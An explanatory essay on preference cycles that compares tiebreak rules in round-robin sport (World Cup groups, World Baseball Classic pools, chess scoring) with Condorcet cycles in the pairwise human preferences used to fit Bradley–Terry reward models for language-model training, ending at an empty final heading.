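# Round-robin cycles, sports tiebreaks and the pairwise human preferences used to train reward models

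## Round robins, preference cycles and reward models

A round robin is a format in which every entrant meets every other entrant. Football leagues, the pool stages of world cups and many chess and tennis events use it, and the entrant with the most wins normally takes first place. But a round robin can end without a champion, even if no match is drawn. Suppose three teams play, and A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Each team then has one win and one loss, so neither total wins nor head-to-head results separate them. Players and fans call this a "circle of death", and organisers have long planned for it. The Ultimate Players Association's *UPA Manual of Tournament Formats* (1994), a handbook for the flying-disc sport of ultimate, has a separate entry for the three-team case.

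The general term is a cycle, meaning a loop of pairwise results such as A over B, B over C and C over A. Cycles can also occur outside sport, for example when companies that build AI chatbots pay people to read two answers to the same question and pick the better one. The companies use these picks to train a reward model, a program that gives each answer a single score. The scores can't reproduce a cycle, because if A scores higher than B and B higher than C, then A scores higher than C, even if people preferred C to A.

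### Cycles and champions

When three players each play one another once and no match is drawn, the three matches can end in eight ways. *On Round-Robin Tournaments with a Unique Maximum Score* (Malinovsky and Moon, 2022) sorts these by the number of wins. In six, one player wins twice and another loses twice. In the other two, the results form a cycle (A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, or the reverse), so each player wins once. If the players are equally good, so that each match is a coin toss, a quarter of three-player round robins therefore end without a leader.

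Malinovsky and Moon also give the chance that one player finishes alone at the top of a larger field of equal players. It is 50 per cent with four players, 63 per cent with six, 58 per cent with seven and 61 per cent with ten. In their simulations it was 78 per cent with 100 players, and they proved that it approaches certainty as the field grows. Because the players are assumed to be equal, these figures describe the effect of luck alone, whereas real entrants also differ in strength.

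A larger field makes both a sole leader and cycles more likely in the long run. According to an American Mathematical Society essay on the mathematics of tournaments, the share of possible tournaments with at least one cycle approaches 100 per cent as the number of teams rises. Both can be true because a cycle may involve only teams in the middle or at the bottom of the table, where it does not affect who finishes first.

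### Transitivity and majority votes

A relation is transitive if A over B and B over C together imply A over C. "Heavier than" is transitive, but "beat in a match" is not. Preference is harder to classify. The American Mathematical Society suggests an experiment in which a person compares eight fruits in all 28 possible pairs and says which fruit in each pair is nicer. Most people who find a cycle in their choices feel they have made a mistake and want to change one of them, whereas a match result stands even when a team has lost to a weaker side.

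A group's majority preferences can form a cycle even when each person's ranking is consistent. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, described this problem in the eighteenth century, and voting theorists call it Condorcet's paradox. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) give the standard example in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*. One third of a population ranks three options A, B, C from best to worst, another third ranks them B, C, A, and the last third ranks them C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A.

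A majority cycle is the circle of death with votes in place of goals. Each option is an entrant, each majority vote on a pair is a match, and the margin is the size of the majority, measured from an even split. A Condorcet winner is an option that a majority prefers to each of the others. It corresponds to a team that wins all its matches, so there can be at most one.

If no pair ties and there is no Condorcet winner, there must be a cycle. Every option loses to some other option, so anyone who keeps stepping from an option to one that beats it will eventually return to an option already visited. A cycle can also exist when there is a Condorcet winner. Liu and colleagues construct a case with four answers in which the fourth beats the other three with 53, 52 and 51 per cent of the vote, while those three form a cycle. They also show that any cycle of more than three options includes three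 that form a cycle themselves. For example, suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle, and if A beats C, then A, C and D do.

Voting theory has several ways to turn pairwise results into a ranking, including Copeland and Borda scores. An option's Copeland score is the number of opponents it beats, regardless of margin. Its Borda score is its average share of the vote across its matchups with all the other options.

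Copeland and Borda scores can put different candidates first even when there is no cycle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* gives an example with 21 voters and four candidates. One candidate wins all three of her pairings, by 13–8, 11–10 and 14–7, so she has the highest Copeland score. The rival who lost to her by one vote beats another candidate 21–0 and has the highest Borda score, with 44 votes across his three pairings to her 38. Philosophers and economists still argue about which of the two should win.

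### How a reward model is made

Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) builds on that.

A language model writes two answers to a prompt, the question or instruction that a user types. A person called an annotator reads both and picks the better one. In *Lecture 2* of a course on this kind of training, Lambert uses a prompt that asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. One answer explains that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. The other mentions "the atmosphere and stuff", and the annotator chooses the first.

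The annotator's choice is only relative, since they pick one answer even when both are right or both are wrong, as Lambert explains in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook. Some developers also ask how strong the preference is, for instance on an eight-point scale, but they often reduce the rating to a win or loss before training, whereas a football league also keeps a record of the goals.

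Human comparisons also cost developers hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars, and Lambert reports that many teams new to the method use AI feedback instead. A language model that compares answers in place of a person is called an AI judge.

Next, the developers fit scores to the choices. Most of them use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that one item beats another depends only on the difference between their scores:

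P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Here rA and rB are the scores of the two answers, and exp is the exponential function. If the scores are equal, the annotator has a 50 per cent chance of picking A. The chance rises to 73 per cent if A leads by one point and 88 per cent if it leads by two. Adding ten to every score leaves these chances unchanged, because they depend only on the difference between the scores.

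Malinovsky (2026), in *Extreme Score Distributions in Countable-Outcome Round-Robin Tournaments of Equally Strong Players*, traces the formula to Ernst Zermelo, who in 1929 analysed the New York chess tournament of 1924, a round robin. Zermelo assumed that each player has a strength, and that a player's chance of winning a game is that strength divided by the sum of the two players' strengths. He then looked for the strengths that made the actual results most probable. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered the model in 1952. The score a reward model gives a response is the logarithm of that response's strength in Zermelo's sense.

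Fitting works much as it did for Zermelo, but on a larger scale. For each comparison, the training program subtracts the rejected answer's score from the chosen answer's score and uses the difference to compute the probability that the formula assigns to the annotator's choice. The loss, which measures how poorly the scores fit that choice, is the negative logarithm of this probability. The loss is 0.13 if the chosen answer leads by two points, 0.69 if the scores are level, and 2.13 if the chosen answer trails by two. The program then adjusts the reward model in small steps to reduce the average loss. The reward model is usually a language model with an extra layer that outputs one number, so unlike a chess rating, which covers only players who have played, it can also score answers that no annotator has seen.

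In the last step, another language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. Training also penalises the language model for drifting too far from its starting point. Liu and colleagues note that if this penalty is small and training runs to its end, the model is prone to collapse onto a single answer. So if three answers form a cycle, the one that happens to get the top score may crowd out the other two.

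Changing the formula that turns scores into probabilities would not remove the difficulty. Liu and colleagues prove that, when no pair ties, scores that agree with every majority exist if and only if the majorities contain no cycle, whatever the formula. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) makes the same criticism of more elaborate designs, such as models that learn from full rankings or score several qualities separately. These still produce a single score or a weighted sum, so they still assume transitivity. Defenders of the Bradley–Terry model claim little more for it than convenience. Lambert describes it as a useful approximation that worked in early RLHF and remained in use.

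### A cycle among 100 annotators

In an invented example, a language model has written three answers, A, B and C, to one prompt, and 100 annotators have each ranked them from best to worst. Forty rank them A, B, C; 20 rank them B, C, A; 35 rank them C, A, B; and 5 rank them A, C, B. Each annotator's ranking determines how they would vote on each pair.

| Annotators | Ranking, best first | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
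|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | A, B, C | A | B | A |
| 20 | B, C, A | B | B | C |
| 35 | C, A, B | A | C | C |
| 5 | A, C, B | A | C | A |
| **Result** | | **A, 80–20** | **B, 60–40** | **C, 55–45** |

The 80 annotators who prefer A to B are the groups of 40, 35 and 5. The 60 who prefer B to C are the groups of 40 and 20, and the 55 who prefer C to A are the groups of 20 and 35. Each of the 100 annotators has consistent preferences, but the majority preferences form a cycle.

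Each answer beats one opponent and loses to the other, so there is no Condorcet winner and all three Copeland scores are one, as in the three-team circle of death. The Borda scores differ, with A averaging 62.5 per cent of the votes, C 47.5 per cent and B 40 per cent. But ranking A first on Borda scores places it above C, even though 55 of the 100 annotators preferred C to A. The Bradley–Terry formula cannot match the counts either. If A gets 80 per cent against B and B gets 60 per cent against C, the formula gives A about 86 per cent against C, but only 45 per cent of the annotators chose A.

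A developer would rarely see the table in this form, because annotators usually compare two answers at a time instead of ranking them all. If the developer collects only two answers for each prompt, the data cannot contain a cycle of three, even if the same annotators would have produced one with a third answer to compare.

Under the rules in the United States Tennis Association's *Breaking Round Robin Ties* (2023), if two players are level on wins, their head-to-head match settles the tie. For three or more, the referee works through a list of steps in a set order, which players can read before play begins. Annotators have no such list. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) observes that practitioners fit the Bradley–Terry model whether or not the data allow an exact score. The fitted scores will still put A, B and C in some order. What serves as the tiebreak rule in preference data,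 and who chose it?

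## How sports break a cycle

In sport, the organisers choose the tiebreak rule and publish it before play begins. If team A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, no calculation based only on their head-to-head wins and losses can separate them. Renaming A as B, B as C and C as A leaves the list of results unchanged, so a calculation that favoured A would have to favour B and C equally. Organisers therefore need other information to separate the teams.

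| Tiebreak | Information it adds | When a three-team cycle survives it |
|---|---|---|
| Margins over all matches | Goals, points or runs | The three totals are equal |
| Mini-league | Margins in matches among the tied teams | The three totals in those matches are equal |
| Strength of opponents | How well each team's opponents did | The three teams' opponents did equally well |
| Outside ranking | Results from before the tournament | Almost never |
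| Replay | New matches | The new matches form another cycle |
| Drawing of lots | None | Never |

### Margins

The simplest information to add is the margin of each match. The Ultimate Players Association gives the example of a three-team pool in which A beats B 15–12, B beats C 14–11 and C beats A 15–12. Each team has won by three points and lost by three, so every point difference is zero. A later step on the association's list is points scored. A has 15 + 12 = 27, B has 12 + 14 = 26 and C has 11 + 15 = 26, so A is first. The organisers then return to the top of the list and separate B and C by their head-to-head result. B beat C, so B is second and C third.

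A finished first only because the match between B and C was slightly lower-scoring than the other two. A scored the most points, 27, but also conceded the most, also 27. Had B beaten C 15–12, all three teams would have scored 27 points. Had B won 16–13, B and C would have scored 28 each and A would have come last.

If all three scores are identical, the association has the two teams in the last match play one more point. The team that scores it comes first, its opponent comes third, and the team sitting out comes second. The association admits that a team's place then depends partly on the round in which it has no match, and tells organisers to get every captain's agreement before play starts.

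The four teams in Group E of the 1994 football World Cup beat one another in a loop. Ireland beat Italy 1–0, Italy beat Norway 1–0, Norway beat Mexico 1–0, and Mexico beat Ireland 2–1. The other two matches were draws, 1–1 between Italy and Mexico and 0–0 between Ireland and Norway. Every team therefore finished with a win, a draw and a loss, with four points and a goal difference of zero. If the two drawn matches had had winners, there would also have been a cycle of three teams.

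| Place | Team | Goals scored and conceded | What decided the place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mexico | 3–3 | Most goals scored |
| 2 | Ireland | 2–2 | Level with Italy on goals, but won their match |
| 3 | Italy | 2–2 | Lost to Ireland, but outscored Norway |
| 4 | Norway | 1–1 | Fewest goals scored |

Mexico won the group despite losing to Norway, who finished last and were eliminated. Italy also advanced, as one of the best third-placed teams.

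Organisers who agree to use margins still have to choose which ones. All five teams in Pool A of the 2023 World Baseball Classic, the sport's main tournament for national teams, finished with two wins and two losses. According to *The wild 5-team tiebreaker, explained* (2023), the tournament ranked them by runs allowed per out recorded in the field. Dividing by outs accounts for some teams spending longer in the field than others. Cuba allowed 15 runs over 108 outs and came first, although it had lost to both Italy and the Netherlands. Italy came second with 17 runs over 108 outs.

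Chinese Taipei scored 26 runs, more than any other team, but allowed 31. It finished last and had to go through qualifying for the next tournament. If the organisers had used run difference, as football uses goal difference, Chinese Taipei would have come fourth on minus five and the Netherlands last on minus six.

### Mini-leagues and the 2026 World Cup

A team can improve its overall goal difference by beating the weakest side in the group by a large margin. Some organisers avoid this by ranking tied teams in a separate table, or mini-league, that counts only the matches between them. UEFA's *Article 15 Equality of points* (2025), a rule for European futsal qualifiers, compares the teams' results in those matches, first by points, then by goal difference, then by goals scored. In a three-team cycle the points are always equal, so goal difference is the first criterion that can separate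 the teams.

FIFA, football's world governing body, moved the mini-league to the top of its list of tiebreakers for the 2026 World Cup. *Match classification in the last round of four-team round-robin tournaments* (Csató and Gyimesi, 2026) lists the old and new orders for teams level on points.

| Step | Until 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Goal difference, all group matches | Points among the tied teams |
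| 2 | Goals scored, all group matches | Goal difference among the tied teams |
| 3 | Points among the tied teams | Goals scored among the tied teams |
| 4 | Goal difference among the tied teams | Goal difference, all group matches |
| 5 | Goals scored among the tied teams | Goals scored, all group matches |
| 6 | Disciplinary record | Disciplinary record |
| 7 | Drawing of lots | FIFA world ranking |

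If the first three steps separate only some of the tied teams, officials apply those steps again to the teams still level, according to FourFourTwo's *Every World Cup 2026 group stage tiebreaker*. Eight of the twelve third-placed teams also advanced in 2026. They came from different groups and had not played each other, so overall goal difference remained the first tiebreak among them, as Robson (2026) explains in *What to know about World Cup tiebreakers*.

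The change can alter who wins a group. Suppose A beats B 1–0, B beats C 3–0 and C beats A 1–0, and all three beat D, A by 5–0 and B and C by 1–0. A, B and C each have six points. Over all matches, A's goal difference is +5, B's is +3 and C's is −1, so A wins under the old order. Counting only the matches between the three tied teams, B has +2, A has zero and C has −2, so B wins under the new order.

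A drawback of the mini-league is that the match between C and D determines whether A or B comes first, although neither plays in it. If C fails to beat D, C is no longer level with A and B, the mini-league shrinks to those two, and A wins the group because it beat B. Under the old order, A wins the group either way, because a team's overall goal difference depends only on its own matches.

Something similar happened at the World Baseball Classic in March 2026. Korea, Australia and Chinese Taipei were competing for second place in Pool C, and a Korean win over Australia would leave them tied, with one win each in the games among the three. The tiebreak was again runs allowed per out, counting only those games, as Fox Sports reported in *South Korea joins Japan in WBC quarterfinals*. Just Baseball's *WBC Pool C Recap* lists the possible outcomes of a Korean win. Korea would go through if it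 won by at least five runs and allowed no more than two. Australia would go through if Korea won by fewer than five and scored seven or fewer. Chinese Taipei, which had already finished its games, would go through if Korea scored at least eight and allowed three or more.

Korea led 6–2 going into the ninth inning, and Australia would have advanced with a loss by that score. Korea then scored one more run and won 7–2. *Korea moves on to quarters with every run needed* (2026) notes that one more Australian run would still have eliminated Korea.

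### Strength of opponents

A chess win has no margin, so chess organisers often break ties using the results of the tied players' opponents. A player's Sonneborn–Berger score is the sum of the final scores of the opponents they beat, plus half the final scores of those they drew with. It is meant to make a win over a strong opponent count for more than a win over a weak one. Leaguepedia, an encyclopedia of competitive play in the video game League of Legends, describes the same method under the name Neustadtl score.

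In a three-player round robin that ends in a cycle, each player's only win is against an opponent who also has one win, so all three Sonneborn–Berger scores are one. The method can separate the players only if they also played others. In the following invented round robin, which has five players and no draws, A, B and C form a cycle below the winner, E.

| Player | Beat | Wins | Sonneborn–Berger score |
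|---|---|---|---|
| E | A, C, D | 3 | 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 |
| B | C, E | 2 | 2 + 3 = 5 |
| C | A, D | 2 | 2 + 1 = 3 |
| A | B, D | 2 | 2 + 1 = 3 |
| D | B | 1 | 2 |

B takes second place because it beat E. A and C are still level, and C goes ahead of A on their head-to-head result. But B also lost to D, the weakest player in the field, whom A and C both beat. Whenever players have the same number of wins against the same field, one who has beaten stronger opponents must also have lost to weaker ones, so the Sonneborn–Berger score favours upsets over steady results.

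The Buchholz score adds up the scores of all a player's opponents, whether the player beat them or not. It can't separate tied players in a round robin, because a player's opponents together have every win except the player's own. The example has ten wins, so A, B and C, with two wins each, all have a Buchholz score of 10 − 2 = 8. The measure is useful in a Swiss tournament, where each round pairs players with similar running scores and nobody plays the whole field, because two players can reach the same score against opponents of very different strength. Swiss tournaments suit large fields because they need far fewer matches than a round robin, and some AI training methods borrow tournament formats for a similar reason.

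The choice of tiebreak method can affect who advances. According to Leaguepedia, Dark Passage took fourth place ahead of Lyon Gaming at the 2013 International Wildcard Tournament based on the tied teams' records against each other. Lyon Gaming would have advanced instead if Neustadtl scores had been used.

### Rankings, replays and lots

An outside ranking will separate almost any group of teams, but it is based on matches played before the tournament and can differ greatly from the results on the pitch. Of the 1994 teams, Italy was fourth in the FIFA ranking at the time, Norway sixth, Ireland fourteenth and Mexico sixteenth. On ranking alone, Norway would have finished second instead of last, and Mexico last instead of first.

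A replay gives the players another chance to settle the matter themselves. But Leaguepedia warns that three teams can produce the same cycle again, perhaps indefinitely, if each has a style of play that suits it against one rival and not the other. How likely this is depends on how reliable the advantage is. *Approximately Strategyproof Tournament Rules in the Probabilistic Setting* (2021) considers three teams arranged in a loop, each with the same probability p of beating the next. Their matches form a cycle if all three favourites win or all three lose, so the chance of a cycle is

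p³ + (1 − p)³

If the teams are equal, the chance of another cycle is one quarter, as before, so breaking the cycle takes 1.3 replays on average. If each favourite wins 90 per cent of the time, the chance is 73 per cent and the average rises to 3.7 replays. The cycle repeats for ever only if the favourites always win. But few tournaments have time for several extra rounds.

The organisers of the 2017 World Baseball Classic limited the replay to one game. In Pool D, Italy had beaten Mexico, Venezuela had beaten Italy, and Mexico had beaten Venezuela. Mexico allowed the fewest runs in those games, 19, but it spent fewer innings in the field, so it allowed the most runs per inning and was eliminated. Italy and Venezuela then played again for second place, and Venezuela won again. A game between two teams can't form a cycle, but the organisers had to use margins to eliminate the third.

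If every other tiebreak fails, organisers can draw lots. The 2026 World Baseball Classic breaks three-way ties by runs allowed per out, then earned runs allowed per out, then batting average and finally lots, according to NBC Sports. League of Legends organisers once also used game length, favouring teams that won quickly or lost slowly. According to Leaguepedia, many people consider both game length and lots unfair.

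### Estimating strength or allocating a prize

A tiebreak can be seen as a measurement, where each team has an underlying strength, every match gives a noisy reading of it, and the final table is an estimate. Csató and Gyimesi use this model in their World Cup simulations. They take each team's strength from its Elo rating, which rises with wins and falls with losses, and draw the goals in each match at random, with more goals likely for the stronger side. They also caution against taking one result at face value. Saudi Arabia beat Argentina in the 2022 group stage, but it would be a serious mistake to assume that Argentina, who won the tournament, would always lose that match.

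If every team has a strength of this kind, a cycle must involve some luck, because A cannot be stronger than B, B stronger than C, and C stronger than A. Goals and runs are then useful evidence about which team is best. But if Leaguepedia is right about styles of play, there may be no true order, because each team could be likely to beat the next in the cycle however often they play.

A single round robin can hardly distinguish these cases. By the formula above, three teams that are each 60 per cent favourites against the next form a cycle 28 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for three equal teams. Telling a 60 per cent favourite from an even contest with reasonable confidence takes about a hundred matches between each pair. In South Korea's KBO baseball league, each pair meets 16 times a season, a lot by the standards of most sports, but luck alone still typically shifts a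 team's share of those wins by about 12 percentage points.

The alternative view is that a tiebreak only allocates a prize, by a procedure everyone accepted in advance. The procedure has to produce a result, treat all entrants alike and be fixed before anyone knows whom it will favour, none of which requires the entrants to have a true order.

The order of organisers' criteria fits this second view better. Anyone who wanted the best estimate of strength would begin with ratings, which draw on many more matches than a group stage does, but FIFA puts its ranking last. The special status of a perfect record, even one achieved by a lucky outsider, also supports this view. Schneider, Schvartzman and Weinberg (2016), in *Condorcet-Consistent and Approximately Strategyproof Tournament Rules*, regard it as non-negotiable in sport that a competitor who wins every match takes the title.

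Organisers care about merit, which is why they draw lots only as a last resort. But there are usually several ways to measure it, and the results don't determine which to use. The World Baseball Classic chose runs allowed over run difference, and in 2023 that choice sent Chinese Taipei to qualifying instead of the Netherlands. A fan can accept that outcome as fair without believing the Netherlands had the better team.

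### Losing on purpose and fixing matches

Teams know the tiebreak rule before they play, so they can also plan around it. The mildest effect is that some matches stop mattering. Csató and Gyimesi call a match unimportant if neither a win nor a loss would change either team's chance of qualifying by more than two percentage points, compared with a goalless draw. They simulated the last round of World Cup groups under different rules and found that putting head-to-head results first made an extra 5.6 per cent of matches unimportant. The total share rose from under 20 per cent in the old format to almost 40 per cent in 2026, although the expansion to 48 teams accounted for more of the rise than the tiebreak did.

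Under the 2026 order, a team can be certain to finish last before its final match begins, and so have nothing to gain by attacking. In a typical case, A has beaten B and C, both of whom have beaten D, and A now plays D while B plays C. Even if D wins, it finishes with only three points. If B and C draw, they both have four. If one of them loses, it also has three, but it ranks above D because it won their earlier match. When overall goal difference came first, D could still overtake that team with a big enough win.

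Some formats even reward a team for losing. At the 2012 Olympics, badminton pairs played in groups of four, and the top two in each group advanced to a knockout. An upset left one of the world's best pairs second in its group, and pairs in other groups realised that losing their last group match would help them avoid that pair until later. Four pairs tried to lose, and officials disqualified them. Each could benefit from losing without an opponent's cooperation.

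In other cases two teams gain together at the expense of a third. The best-known example is the 1982 World Cup match between West Germany and Austria in Gijón. Algeria, which had already finished its matches, had beaten West Germany and lost to Austria, and all three had beaten Chile. A West German win would complete a circle of death, leaving the three teams level on points, and goal difference would decide who advanced. A win by one or two goals would take both European teams through, a win by four would eliminate Austria, and a draw or defeat would eliminate West Germany. West Germany scored early, both sides then all but stopped playing, and the match ended 1–0. Nobody formally investigated it, but many fans believed the teams had agreed on the result beforehand.

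The same opportunity arose in Pool B of the 2026 World Baseball Classic. If Mexico beat Italy while scoring four runs or fewer, both teams would advance and the United States, which had already played all its games, would be eliminated. The *2026 World Baseball Classic Standings* show that Italy beat Mexico instead and finished with four wins.

Schneider and colleagues prove that no reasonable rule can remove this temptation completely. They assume that there are at least three players, that each pair plays once, that there are no draws, and that the players know in advance how every match would go. A tournament rule takes the results and gives each player a probability of winning a single prize, and it must give the prize with certainty to a player who wins every match. Two players may fix the match between them, and they care only about the chance that one of them wins the prize, perhaps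 because they are teammates or one has bribed the other. Under any such rule, some sets of results let a pair raise their joint chance by at least one third.

The proof uses a three-way cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The three players' chances of the prize add up to one, so at least one pair has a joint chance of two thirds or less. Suppose it is A and B. If A deliberately loses to B, then B has beaten both opponents and must receive the prize, so the pair's joint chance rises to one. The same argument works for the other two pairs. Schneider and colleagues extend the proof to a larger field by adding players who lose to all of the original three.

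They also prove that in a knockout with a random draw, a pair can never raise its joint chance of winning by more than 33⅓ percentage points, the lowest limit any rule can achieve. Rules that award the prize to the player with the most wins do much worse, however they break ties. If five players each beat two others, some pair has a joint chance of at most 40 per cent. That pair can fix its match to give one of them a third win and the title, a gain of at least 60 percentage points. As the field grows, the possible gain approaches 100 points. Larger groups of conspirators can also gain more. No rule can keep the possible gain below 40 points for groups of three, and this minimum approaches 50 points as the groups grow.

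Drawing lots is the safest way to break a three-way cycle against collusion by a pair. Each player has a one-in-three chance, so a pair can raise its combined chance of winning by at most one third. A tiebreak that names one champion leaves the other two with no chance, so by colluding they can go from no chance to a certain win for one of them. In the example from ultimate, A takes first place with 27 points. If B had deliberately lost to C, C would have won both its matches and the pool. Breaking the tie by margin therefore looks more justified than drawing lots, but it gives the other two teams a stronger motive to cheat.

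The theorem depends heavily on the players knowing how the matches will go. Suppose instead that each player is a 60 per cent favourite against the next in the loop, and that lots settle any cycle. Before play starts, any two players have a 66.7 per cent chance that one of them wins the tournament. If the favourite in their match agrees to lose, that chance rises to only 70.7 per cent, because the player who benefits must still beat the third player. With 90 per cent favourites, the same agreement raises it to 90.7 per cent, a gain of 24 points.

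Organisers can reduce the temptation to fix matches by limiting what players know. After 1982, World Cup organisers began scheduling the last two matches in each group at the same time. Schneider and colleagues suggest that organisers of a random knockout should publish the draw as late as possible, because two players who know the draw can gain up to three times as much from fixing a match.

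## Where cycles in preference data come from

When three teams beat one another in a loop, the results stand whether luck or playing style produced them. The cause matters more when annotators' choices form a loop, because those choices are meant to show which answers people prefer. Such a loop can have four causes. Annotators make random mistakes. Majority votes can form a loop even when each annotator's choices are consistent. One person may judge different pairs by different qualities. The way the answers appear on the screen, or how closely the annotator reads them, can also affect a choice.

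### Random error

According to Birnbaum's *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (2011), a person who lifts a 100-gram and a 105-gram gold coin once each will judge the lighter one heavier about 20 per cent of the time. With a third coin of 110 grams, the same person could easily report a cycle, judging the 100-gram coin heavier than the 105, the 105 heavier than the 110, and the 110 heavier than the 100. Since the coins have a true order by weight, any such cycle must be a mistake.

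The chance of such a loop is easy to work out. Suppose A is better than B and B is better than C, and each of the three judgments is wrong with probability e, independently of the others. The cycle "A over B, B over C, C over A" takes one mistake, in the last pair, and has probability e(1 − e)². The opposite cycle takes mistakes in the other two pairs and has probability e²(1 − e). Together:

e(1 − e)² + e²(1 − e) = e(1 − e)

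An error rate of 10 per cent produces cycles 9 per cent of the time, and an error rate of 20 per cent produces them 16 per cent of the time. The maximum is 25 per cent, at an error rate of 50 per cent, where every judgment is a coin toss. At an error rate of 10 per cent, one cycle has a probability of 8.1 per cent and its reverse 0.9 per cent, so a surplus of one over the other doesn't prove that anyone has cyclic preferences.

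Nobody can observe e directly without knowing the true order. But a developer can show an annotator the same pair twice. The two judgments agree if both are right or both are wrong, so the probability s that a judgment repeats is (1 − e)² + e², or 1 − 2e(1 − e). Rearranging gives

chance of a cycle = e(1 − e) = (1 − s)/2

If annotators make the same choice 82 per cent of the time when they see a pair again, noise alone should turn 9 per cent of triples into cycles. A much higher rate of cycles suggests another cause.

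The formula assumes that the error rate is the same for every pair, but close pairs are usually harder. Suppose the person with the coins is wrong 20 per cent of the time on each neighbouring pair and 5 per cent of the time on the lightest and heaviest. The chance of a cycle is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.95, or 7 per cent, while the formula would give 12 per cent from the average repeat rate. Differences between people affect the formula's accuracy less. In an experiment Birnbaum describes, 327 people chose twice between the same gambles. The 183 most reliable had estimated error rates of 0 to 4 per cent, depending on the pair, and the other 144 had rates of 9 to 32 per cent. If each person's error rate is the same for all pairs, the formula still gives the right average for the whole group, because the chance of a cycle falls linearly as s rises.

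The errors must also be independent. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) describes two imaginary judges that break this assumption. One draws a random ranking before each run and answers every question from it. It never produces a cycle, but the formula would predict a cycle rate of 25 per cent because the judge repeats a given choice only half the time from run to run. The other gives the same cyclic answers in every run, so the formula would predict no cycles. Pokharel and colleagues found a milder mismatch between cycles and stability when three AI judges ranked homeless households and emergency patients by priority. The Llama model produced the fewest cycles, but the Qwen model's rankings were the most stable between runs.

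### Majorities of consistent people

Suppose three answers to a medical question differ in accuracy, clarity and tone.

| Quality | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A | B | C |
| Clarity | B | C | A |
| Tone | C | A | B |

If one annotator cares only about accuracy, another only about clarity and a third only about tone, their votes can form the cycle in Condorcet's paradox. Nobody has made a mistake, so asking the same people again would produce the same cycle.

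The probability of a majority cycle depends on how people's rankings vary. Voting theorists often start by assuming that each person is equally likely to hold any ranking. Three options can be ranked in six ways, so three annotators can hold 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 combinations of rankings. A cycle occurs only if each annotator holds a different one of the three rankings in the table, or a different one of their three reversals. There are six ways to assign each set to the annotators, so 12 of the 216 combinations form a cycle, or 5.6 per cent.

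With more annotators the probability rises towards

1/4 − (3/2π) × arcsin(1/3) ≈ 8.8 per cent

The quarter is the chance of a cycle if three independent coin tosses decided the majorities. The subtraction is needed because a person who ranks A over B and B over C can't also rank C over A, which makes a cycle among the three majorities less likely. Liu and colleagues assumed instead that every way of dividing a population among the six rankings is equally likely, and a simulation gave a cycle about 6 per cent of the time.

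These figures are for three answers, and more answers give more chances for a cycle. Liu and colleagues prove that with n answers and at least three annotators who rank at random, the probability of some majority cycle is at least

1 − c₁ × exp(−c₂n)

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. A short calculation for three annotators shows why. Divide the answers into separate groups of three. Each group has a 1-in-18 chance of being a cycle, independently of the others, so the chance that none is a cycle is 17/18 multiplied by itself once for every group. With 30 answers, the chance of at least one cycle is therefore at least 44 per cent, and with 300 it is at least 99.7 per cent.

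A cycle among 300 answers may not matter to a developer who wants only the best one. Liu and colleagues show that, if no pair ties, there is exactly one way to divide the answers into layers so that each layer is a single answer or a cycle, and every answer beats all the answers in lower layers. There is therefore a clear best answer unless the top layer is a cycle.

A second theorem concerns the top layer. The chance that a Condorcet winner exists falls towards zero as answers are added. With three annotators, it falls roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of answers, so four times as many answers halve it. Both theorems also hold when some answers are better than others. Each answer then has a weight, which must stay between two fixed limits however many answers there are. An annotator ranks the answers by drawing first place with probabilities proportional to the weights,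 then drawing second place the same way from the remaining answers, and so on.

That last condition matters. Suppose one answer has a weight of 20 and 999 others have a weight of 1. Each annotator prefers the favourite to any given rival with a probability of 95 per cent, and a majority of three annotators does so with a probability of 99.3 per cent, so the favourite should still lose to about seven of its 999 rivals. With 101 annotators, its chance of losing to any of them is practically zero. The theorem still holds, because it fixes the number of annotators while the number of answers grows without limit, but a developer comparing a handful of answers is far from that situation. Random ranking is also a poor model of how people judge answers to a prompt with one correct answer, which most careful annotators would put first. The theorems show that cycles can be unavoidable in a large enough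 set of answers, but a developer can't use them to predict how many to expect.

### One person judging by several qualities

The table of accuracy, clarity and tone can also produce a cycle in one person's choices. An annotator who always picks the answer that is better on two of the three qualities will choose A over B, B over C and C over A, even if they apply this rule without error. May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, used experiments to argue that in many economic situations no scale of utility can represent a person's preferences, even approximately.

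*Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969) describes another rule that leads to cycles. An employer cares more about intelligence than experience but knows that intelligence test scores are unreliable. So the employer picks the applicant with the higher score if the scores differ by more than three points, and otherwise picks the more experienced one. Suppose the applicants are as follows.

| Applicant | IQ | Years of experience |
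|---|---|---|
| A | 114 | 6 |
| B | 117 | 4 |
| C | 120 | 2 |

The employer prefers A to B and B to C on experience, because each pair is only three points apart. But C is six points ahead of A, so the employer prefers C to A. An annotator could produce the same kind of cycle by choosing the better-written answer when the difference in accuracy is small and the more accurate answer when it is large.

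Tversky tested the idea with five gambles. The first paid $5.00 with a 7 in 24 chance, and each one after that paid 25 cents less than the one before but had a slightly higher chance of winning, ending with $4.00 at 11 in 24. Eighteen Harvard students took a preliminary test, and Tversky invited back the eight whose choices suggested a cycle. Over five weekly sessions, these eight compared every pair 20 times. Six of them had cycles in their majority choices. The first participant chose each gamble over the one paying 25 cents less 75 to 85 per cent of the time, but chose the $5.00 gamble over the $4.00 gamble only 15 per cent of the time.

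Another participant explained choosing the higher payoff when the gambles were similar and the better chance of winning when they were far apart. When Tversky explained transitivity to the participants, they were almost certain that their own preferences satisfied it.

### Presentation and attention

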